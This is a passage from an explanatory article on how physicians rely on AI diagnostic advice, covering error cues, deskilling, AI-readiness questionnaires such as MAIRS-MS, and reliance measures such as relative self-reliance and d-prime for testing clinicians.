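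The gain is encouraging but could be small. Because physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light also gave physicians the output of three other models, so they could have scored higher by rejecting every red recommendation, without thinking harder about any of them.

The errors the researchers planted may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, because ChatGPT didn't make them itself. When a language model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the notes contain a misleading remark, other models reading the same notes may make the same mistake and show a green light. A hospital should therefore test such a system on a model's natural errors before relying on it.

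The two trials suggest that trained physicians could still benefit from a better display. They don't show whether training or better design helps more, because all the participants had the training. They also don't show that the cues undo about half of the harm from wrong advice (7.6 of 14.0 points), because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

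A simpler change is to make physicians record their own opinion before the advice appears. UCLA Health argues that delaying a model's cues may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Committing to an opinion first also makes a physician less likely to repeat the model's errors.

Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) had pre-clerkship students form their own judgements before seeing notes written by AI. Combining their judgements with the AI's notes had little effect on the quality of the students' own notes. The students balanced the AI's conciseness against its omissions fairly well. The researchers suggest that forming judgements first may explain why the AI did no harm, but there was no group that saw the AI's notes first, so this can't be confirmed from the study.

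The experiments by Pesapane's and Xu's teams, which did vary the order, give only modest support for forming an opinion first. Doing so also takes time, and a physician who has written down an opinion may defend it against better advice.

### Should hospitals and developers carry the burden?

If physicians are still this vulnerable after 20 hours of training, perhaps hospitals should not rely on them to catch bad advice. Qazi's group concludes from its first trial that language models need robust safeguards before widespread deployment. A hospital can test a classifier on 1,000 bedside films, whereas one physician may see a few dozen in a month and never learn which labels were wrong. A software correction also reaches every user at once, including those exhausted at the end of a night shift, while a course has to be repeated for each new intake of residents.

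Experience with deployment supports this view. In a survey of the field, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) and the American Medical Association report that roughly 60 per cent of AI pilots never reach sustained use. They add that performance degrades in environments a system wasn't designed for, and when monitoring is too weak to detect failure early. Bedside scepticism can't replace monitoring, because a slow rise in the error rate can't be seen from one patient to the next.

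But a hospital's safeguards only cover what someone can know in advance. The risk score's developers could not know that this woman took a beta-blocker, and no committee would have read the ambulance crew's note. Physicians also consult tools such as OpenEvidence on their own initiative, often on subjects outside their field, and a hospital can't monitor software it never bought. Safeguards make mistakes too. If a traffic light shows green for a wrong diagnosis, only the physician can still catch the error, and the green light may have made her less watchful.

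So the hospital should handle problems that show up across many patients, and the physician should handle those particular to her own. With this division, the hospital could replace a general course on language models with training on where its own tools fail, using examples from its own records. An hour of that might be more useful than 20 hours of AI literacy training, but only a trial comparing the two could show it.

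### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could damage physicians' abilities. Deskilling is losing skills, never-skilling is failing to develop them, and mis-skilling is learning a model's errors as if they were correct. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

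Skill loss matters even to a physician who expects to use AI for every patient. In the earlier example, a physician who was right 80 per cent of the time needed a warning sign at least 2.25 times as common in the model's errors as in its correct answers to justify overriding the model. If her accuracy falls to 70 per cent, the sign must be about 3.9 times as common. A sign that is three times as common would have justified an override before but no longer does. As her skill declines, she has fewer good reasons to disagree with the model and becomes less useful as a check on it.

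The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Cottingham describes a study in which endoscopists found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, less often after a period of working with AI than before it. The decline is consistent with deskilling, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

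Another report found that radiology residents' error rates fell after they examined X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at Cincinnati, told Cottingham that the two studies aren't really comparable, because their populations, designs and specialties differ. The studies may also measure different things. If the residents still had the AI's help when the researchers counted their errors, the result shows that the AI was useful but is little evidence of their own skill. Turner suspects that AI erodes skill when it replaces effort and may build it when it demands effort, but she describes the evidence so far as "sparks of signal".

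Evidence from outside medicine is also suggestive. McGrath and colleagues cite work by Shen and Tamkin (2026) indicating that people who rely on generative AI for efficiency may not develop some skills as a result.

Never-skilling remains a hypothesis. Experienced endoscopists can't provide evidence for it, because they learned their skills before the AI arrived. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his colleagues propose three ways it could happen. Students may never practise clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers, they may not learn when to verify an output, and they may stop monitoring their own uncertainty. Each is plausible, but Cottingham notes that few data exist. A direct test would have to follow trainees who learned with different amounts of AI and then examine them without it, which could take years, and the tools would have changed by then.

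Liu's team wants students first to show that they can reason independently, then to practise finding AI's errors, and only later to learn to work with it in patient care. Developments Today calls the order of these steps the key variable in the proposal. Cincinnati, by contrast, had its first AI application ready for a clinical skills course in autumn 2022 and now uses AI from the first year.

Liu's approach is more cautious, but it assumes a school controls when students start using AI. According to Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, when teachers don't openly show how they use AI, residents use it badly and in private. A school that wants proof of independent reasoning will have to watch students work without AI, because it can't assume they have been doing this on their own.

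## How can these competencies be measured?

A medical school can check whether its teaching works by asking students how capable they feel, testing what they know, watching them work, or recording how they respond to a model's advice over many cases. A good result means something different for each method.

| Measure | Example | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Agreeing with "I can explain the limitations of AI technology" | The physician believes she can |
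| Knowledge test | Working out what share of a model's flags are right where 2 per cent of patients are ill | She can do it when someone asks |
| Observed performance | Interpreting a saliency map in front of an examiner | She can apply what she knows to a case, at least while being watched |
| Reliance on advice | Deciding on many cases with advice that is sometimes wrong | She follows good advice and resists bad advice at known rates |

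### What a readiness questionnaire measures

Karaca, Çalışkan and Demir (2021) developed one of the most widely translated questionnaires, the *Medical artificial intelligence readiness scale for medical students (MAIRS-MS)*. They collected 220 suggestions from a panel of experts and students, reduced them to 27 statements and dropped five after a first trial. Students rate the remaining 22 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into four groups called cognition, ability, vision and ethics. They include "I can explain how AI systems are trained", but none deals with interpreting an explanation of a prediction or rejecting a model's advice.

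To validate the scale, the researchers analysed 544 responses from one Turkish university to see which statements went together, then checked the grouping on 321 responses from another. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. It was 0.877 for the whole scale and 0.632 for the ethics statements. These analyses compare students' answers only with one another, so a student who wrongly believes he is good at everything raises alpha as much as one who is right. Karaca and colleagues accordingly say that they measure perceived readiness.

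Later work has mostly confirmed the scale's structure. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* found strong evidence for its internal consistency but only limited evidence that its statements cover the right content. Of two Persian versions, *Psychometric properties of the persian version of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness* kept all 22 statements and *Psychometric evaluation of Persian version of medical artificial intelligence readiness scale* kept 20. The Chinese validation, *Translation and psychometric validation of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale (MAIRS-MS)*, reports strong reliability but warns that educators might mistake the scores for definitive evidence of competence.

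That warning matters because teachers use the scale to judge courses. *Effect of a flipped classroom course to foster medical students’ AI literacy* used an adapted version with a single group of students learning about AI in medical imaging, and their self-rated readiness rose. The students may have become more competent, or just more comfortable with the vocabulary. A good course could even lower the scores, because a student who has just learned that a classifier can respond to the letters on an X-ray may feel less sure of choosing the right AI tool for a problem.

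Few studies directly compare self-ratings with performance. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that people who complete eHEALS, a 2006 questionnaire about finding and using health information online, consistently overestimate their skills. For AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on a system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in this behaviour. They accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in how often people used the system's explanations. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown calibrated trust, because someone who follows all advice, good and bad, can describe that habit accurately.

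### Why a rise in trust is not enough

Even if a model deserves more trust, a higher average score on a trust questionnaire can hide trust in the wrong cases.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three US physicians to compare AI answers to 315 examination and textbook cases with images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, which let it search guidelines or use a clinical calculator and show the steps, from o3 without tools, and from the older GPT-4o. The physicians found the reasoning of o3 with tools more trustworthy in 84 per cent of cases and ranked its answer first in 154 cases. But o3 with tools included the right answer in only 35 per cent of cases, even though it could list up to five answers for each, and 49 of its 154 top-ranked answers were wrong.

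The physicians' rankings partly followed accuracy. They put 105 of the model's 110 right answers first, compared with 49 of its 205 wrong ones. However, they had to rank three answers each time, so when all three were wrong, the least bad one still came first. Yan and colleagues call the rankings "behavioral trust", but the physicians only stated which answer they would be willing to adopt. Another language model judged which answers were right.

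*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance through people's decisions, and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. But only two of the experiments used participants with relevant expertise, so most of this evidence comes from laypeople.

### Knowledge tests and clinical stations

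A knowledge test has right answers, so it is harder to pass on confidence alone. It can measure whether physicians know that a model may be systematically biased, which two-thirds of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did not know, but not whether they would remember this late at night when they see a plausible label.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students*, recommend combining several formats. Their experts rated 21 competencies in two Delphi rounds and proposed a different test for each type:

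- For knowledge, a bank of at least 50 questions, most with a single right answer.
- For attitudes, situational judgement tests, in which students choose between possible responses to a dilemma, such as a patient who questions an AI-assisted diagnosis.
- For skills, an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students complete simulated clinical tasks and examiners mark them against fixed criteria.

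Students would take tests in their first semester, before their clinical placements, and after them. The OSCE tasks include an AI misdiagnosis that leads to a dispute with a patient, and AI-written notes that conflict with the clinical findings.

The OSCE's scoring scale gives 20 points for verifying data, 30 for ethical judgement and 50 for communication. The published criterion for ethical judgement requires the student to correctly cite China's Personal Information Protection Law when handling patient data. For communication, the student must explain the limits of the AI's suggestions in plain language. A student could meet both criteria, earn 80 points and still accept the wrong diagnosis. Adding points for the final decision would be a simple improvement.

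So far, the consensus is based on expert agreement and includes no results from students. The paper gives the panel's size as 32 in some places and 51 in others. The evidence it cites for situational judgement tests comes from their use in selecting candidates, not from tests of AI use.

The other proposals from 2026 are no further along. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou found no validated instrument for trust calibration or for interpreting explanations, though she did not audit every existing scale. She presents her own framework as a hypothesis to test. McGrath and colleagues have not yet reported results for their "AI-fail" cases, which could become a good examination format. *AI Competency* suggests testing whether physicians can choose the right AI tool for a clinical setting, which would require performance figures that vendors often don't publish. Of these instruments, only MAIRS-MS has published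 validation, and that validation covers only perceived readiness.

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) station on saliency maps would be easy to build. Students could look at a chest X-ray that an AI has labeled "pneumonia" and marked with a red patch, then say what the patch shows, what it doesn't show and what they would do next. If every patch in the examination were in the wrong place, students could pass by distrusting all of them. The station should therefore include some X-rays with a well-placed patch but a wrong label, and some with a misplaced patch but a correct label.

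Examiners could also ask the student to predict whether covering part of the film would change the label, then run the classifier to check. This would test understanding more directly than asking whether she understood the map, as Brown and colleagues did with feature scores. Since maps can mislead, "the map doesn't show that" should sometimes be the best answer.

### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance with two rates. The physician makes a decision, sees the model's advice and then decides again. Her relative AI reliance is the rate at which she accepts good advice that she needed:

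relative AI reliance = cases where she was first wrong, the model was right and she switched to its answer ÷ all cases where she was first wrong and the model was right

Her relative self-reliance is the rate at which she resists bad advice that could have misled her:

relative self-reliance = cases where she was first right, the model was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases where she was first right and the model was wrong

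Suppose a physician's first answer is right in 70 of 100 cases and the model's in 85. She never changes her answer when the model agrees with her or when both are wrong.

| First answers | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 61 | 61 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the physician right | 9 | 3 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The physician accepts good advice 75 per cent of the time (18 of 24) and resists bad advice 33 per cent of the time (3 of 9). Using the model has improved her accuracy from 70 to 82 per cent, but she would have reached 85 by always accepting its answer. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the model together do better than either alone, so hers is not appropriate. She rejected six correct answers from the model, so to do better than it, she would have needed to resist its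 bad advice in at least seven of the nine cases.

A simpler method counts how often the physician's final answer agrees with the model's, regardless of her first answer. Measured this way, she followed right advice in 79 of 85 cases (93 per cent) and rejected wrong advice in 3 of 15 (20 per cent). But her first answer was already right in 61 of the 79 cases, and already wrong in six of the 12 cases where she followed wrong advice. Measuring what the advice changed therefore requires her first answers. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method.

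### Telling good advice from bad

A physician can raise her first rate just by accepting more advice, which will usually lower the second. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this general leaning from the ability to tell good advice from bad. The ability is called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

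Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero. The physician accepts 75 per cent of good advice and 67 per cent of bad advice, so her d′ is 0.67 − 0.43, about 0.24. A d′ of zero would mean she accepted both equally often. Her leaning is minus the average of the two z values, about −0.55, and the negative sign means she tends to accept advice.

The next table compares her with four other physicians who start with the same first answers.

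| Physician | Good advice accepted | Bad advice resisted | Final accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 18 of 24 | 3 of 9 | 82% | 0.24 |
| Never accepts | 0 of 24 | 9 of 9 | 70% | None |
| Always accepts | 24 of 24 | 0 of 9 | 85% | None |
| More discerning | 18 of 24 | 6 of 9 | 85% | 1.11 |
| More discerning, and readier to accept | 22 of 24 | 4 of 9 | 87% | 1.24 |

Final accuracy can't distinguish the physician who accepts all the model's advice from the one who is fairly good at spotting its errors, since both score 85 per cent. If the hospital switched to a worse model, the first physician's accuracy would fall too, while the second could still catch some of the errors.

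The same calculation changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 laypeople judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. The second-to-last column is approximate because it is calculated from the group averages.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | Trust (out of 7) |
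|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 4.45 |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 0.23 | 4.40 |

Participants who saw no explanations mostly kept their first answers, whatever the AI advised. They rejected bad advice 72 per cent of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise it, but they also rejected good advice 70 per cent of the time. People shown highlighted words accepted more good advice (a borderline result, p = 0.05) but not significantly more bad advice, so their discernment may have improved a little. Their reported trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

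Other explanations seem to affect how readily people accept advice more than how well they tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to accept good advice than explanations based on features did, but people who saw examples resisted bad advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. However, people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (37.7 against 40.0 per cent), and the study cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

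A physician can have a good d′ without understanding the model. In the cases that count as good advice, her first answer was wrong, and she may have been unsure of it. If she switches whenever she feels unsure, she will accept more good advice than bad even if she knows nothing about where the model fails. Researchers can check for this by recording her confidence before she sees the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did.

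### How planted errors distort a test

The physician in the example met only nine cases in which bad advice could mislead her. She resisted it in three, so her true rate of resisting bad advice could be from about 7 to 70 per cent, and her d′ from about −0.8 to 1.3. To measure the rate to within 10 percentage points, an examiner would need about 85 such cases, or roughly 950 cases in all. Most experiments use far fewer. The Johns Hopkins team showed each physician two wrong suggestions, and Qazi's first trial had three per physician.

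Researchers therefore increase the share of wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but they chose 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on eight of them. Participants' first answers were right only about 55 per cent of the time, so each person's resistance to bad advice was still measured on only four or five reviews, where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

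Adding errors also changes which behaviour works best. Suppose an examiner gives the physician 100 cases, half of which the model gets wrong, and her own accuracy stays the same both on cases the model gets right and on cases it gets wrong. When only one of them is right, it is the model about 32 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent on ordinary cases. The habits that raised her accuracy from 70 to 82 per cent on ordinary cases would lower it from about 66 to 56 per cent in the test.

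A physician who notices this will sensibly become more suspicious, and her score will reflect caution that she has no reason to show on the ward. Where errors are rare, she may check less carefully and miss more of them. Dratsch and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so that they had some reason to trust the program. Reporting d′ and leaning separately also helps, because a general increase in suspicion should mainly affect the leaning. But if physicians also examine each film more closely in a test, d′ will be too high as well.

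Asking physicians for an answer before showing them the AI's advice also differs from practice, because on a ward the AI's label is often on the screen before the physician has looked at the film. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer. If committing to an answer makes a physician defend it, she will look better at resisting bad advice and worse at accepting good advice than she would on the ward. An examiner could show the advice first on a random half of the cases. The examiner wouldn't learn what the physician would have answered alone in those cases, but could see whether her overall accuracy depends on the order.

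Tests also go out of date. *AI Competency* points out that AI tools may change drastically within a few years and asks what should trigger an update. For example, a question about language models favouring the answer in a certain position would have described a real weakness in 2023 but is out of date for newer models. Yan and colleagues had to use o3 because newer models no longer showed users which tools they had called. A question about prevalence will last much longer than one about a particular model's mistakes. To test knowledge of those mistakes, a school needs a supply of recent errors and should retire them when the hospital changes its software.

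### A test of all three competencies

A school could build a test now from parts that researchers have used or that examiners can mark objectively.

| Competency | Task | How to mark it | Evidence for the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fluency | Read a short summary of a model's test data and choose the accuracy figure that applies to each of several patients | Compare with the model's measured results for such patients | The figures exist for some models, such as Epic's; the format needs a trial |
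| Explanation literacy | Say what a saliency map shows, then predict whether covering part of the film will change the label | Run the classifier on the covered film | Auditors can check models this way; its use in examinations needs a trial |
| Calibrated trust | Decide on old cases before and after seeing a model's advice | Compare with the known diagnoses | Ten of the 22 reviewed studies used these measures, mostly with laypeople |

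For example, a student who chose the Epic sepsis model's overall AUROC for a patient admitted from the emergency department would lose the mark. For the third part, examiners should use errors the model actually made and keep them about as rare as in practice. A second set with more errors would provide extra cases of bad advice, and comparing the student's leaning in the two sets would show how much the added errors had changed her behaviour. She could also complete MAIRS-MS beforehand, so the school could see whether students who feel ready perform better.

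The test would be more useful for judging a course than an individual. A physician who worked through 100 cases like those in the example would meet only about nine in which bad advice could mislead them, too few to fail a student fairly. If 50 trained and 50 untrained physicians took the test, each group would meet about 450 such cases, enough to measure its resistance to within 4 or 5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some physicians are much more resistant than others. The school could then detect a course that raised resistance from 33 to 45 per cent.
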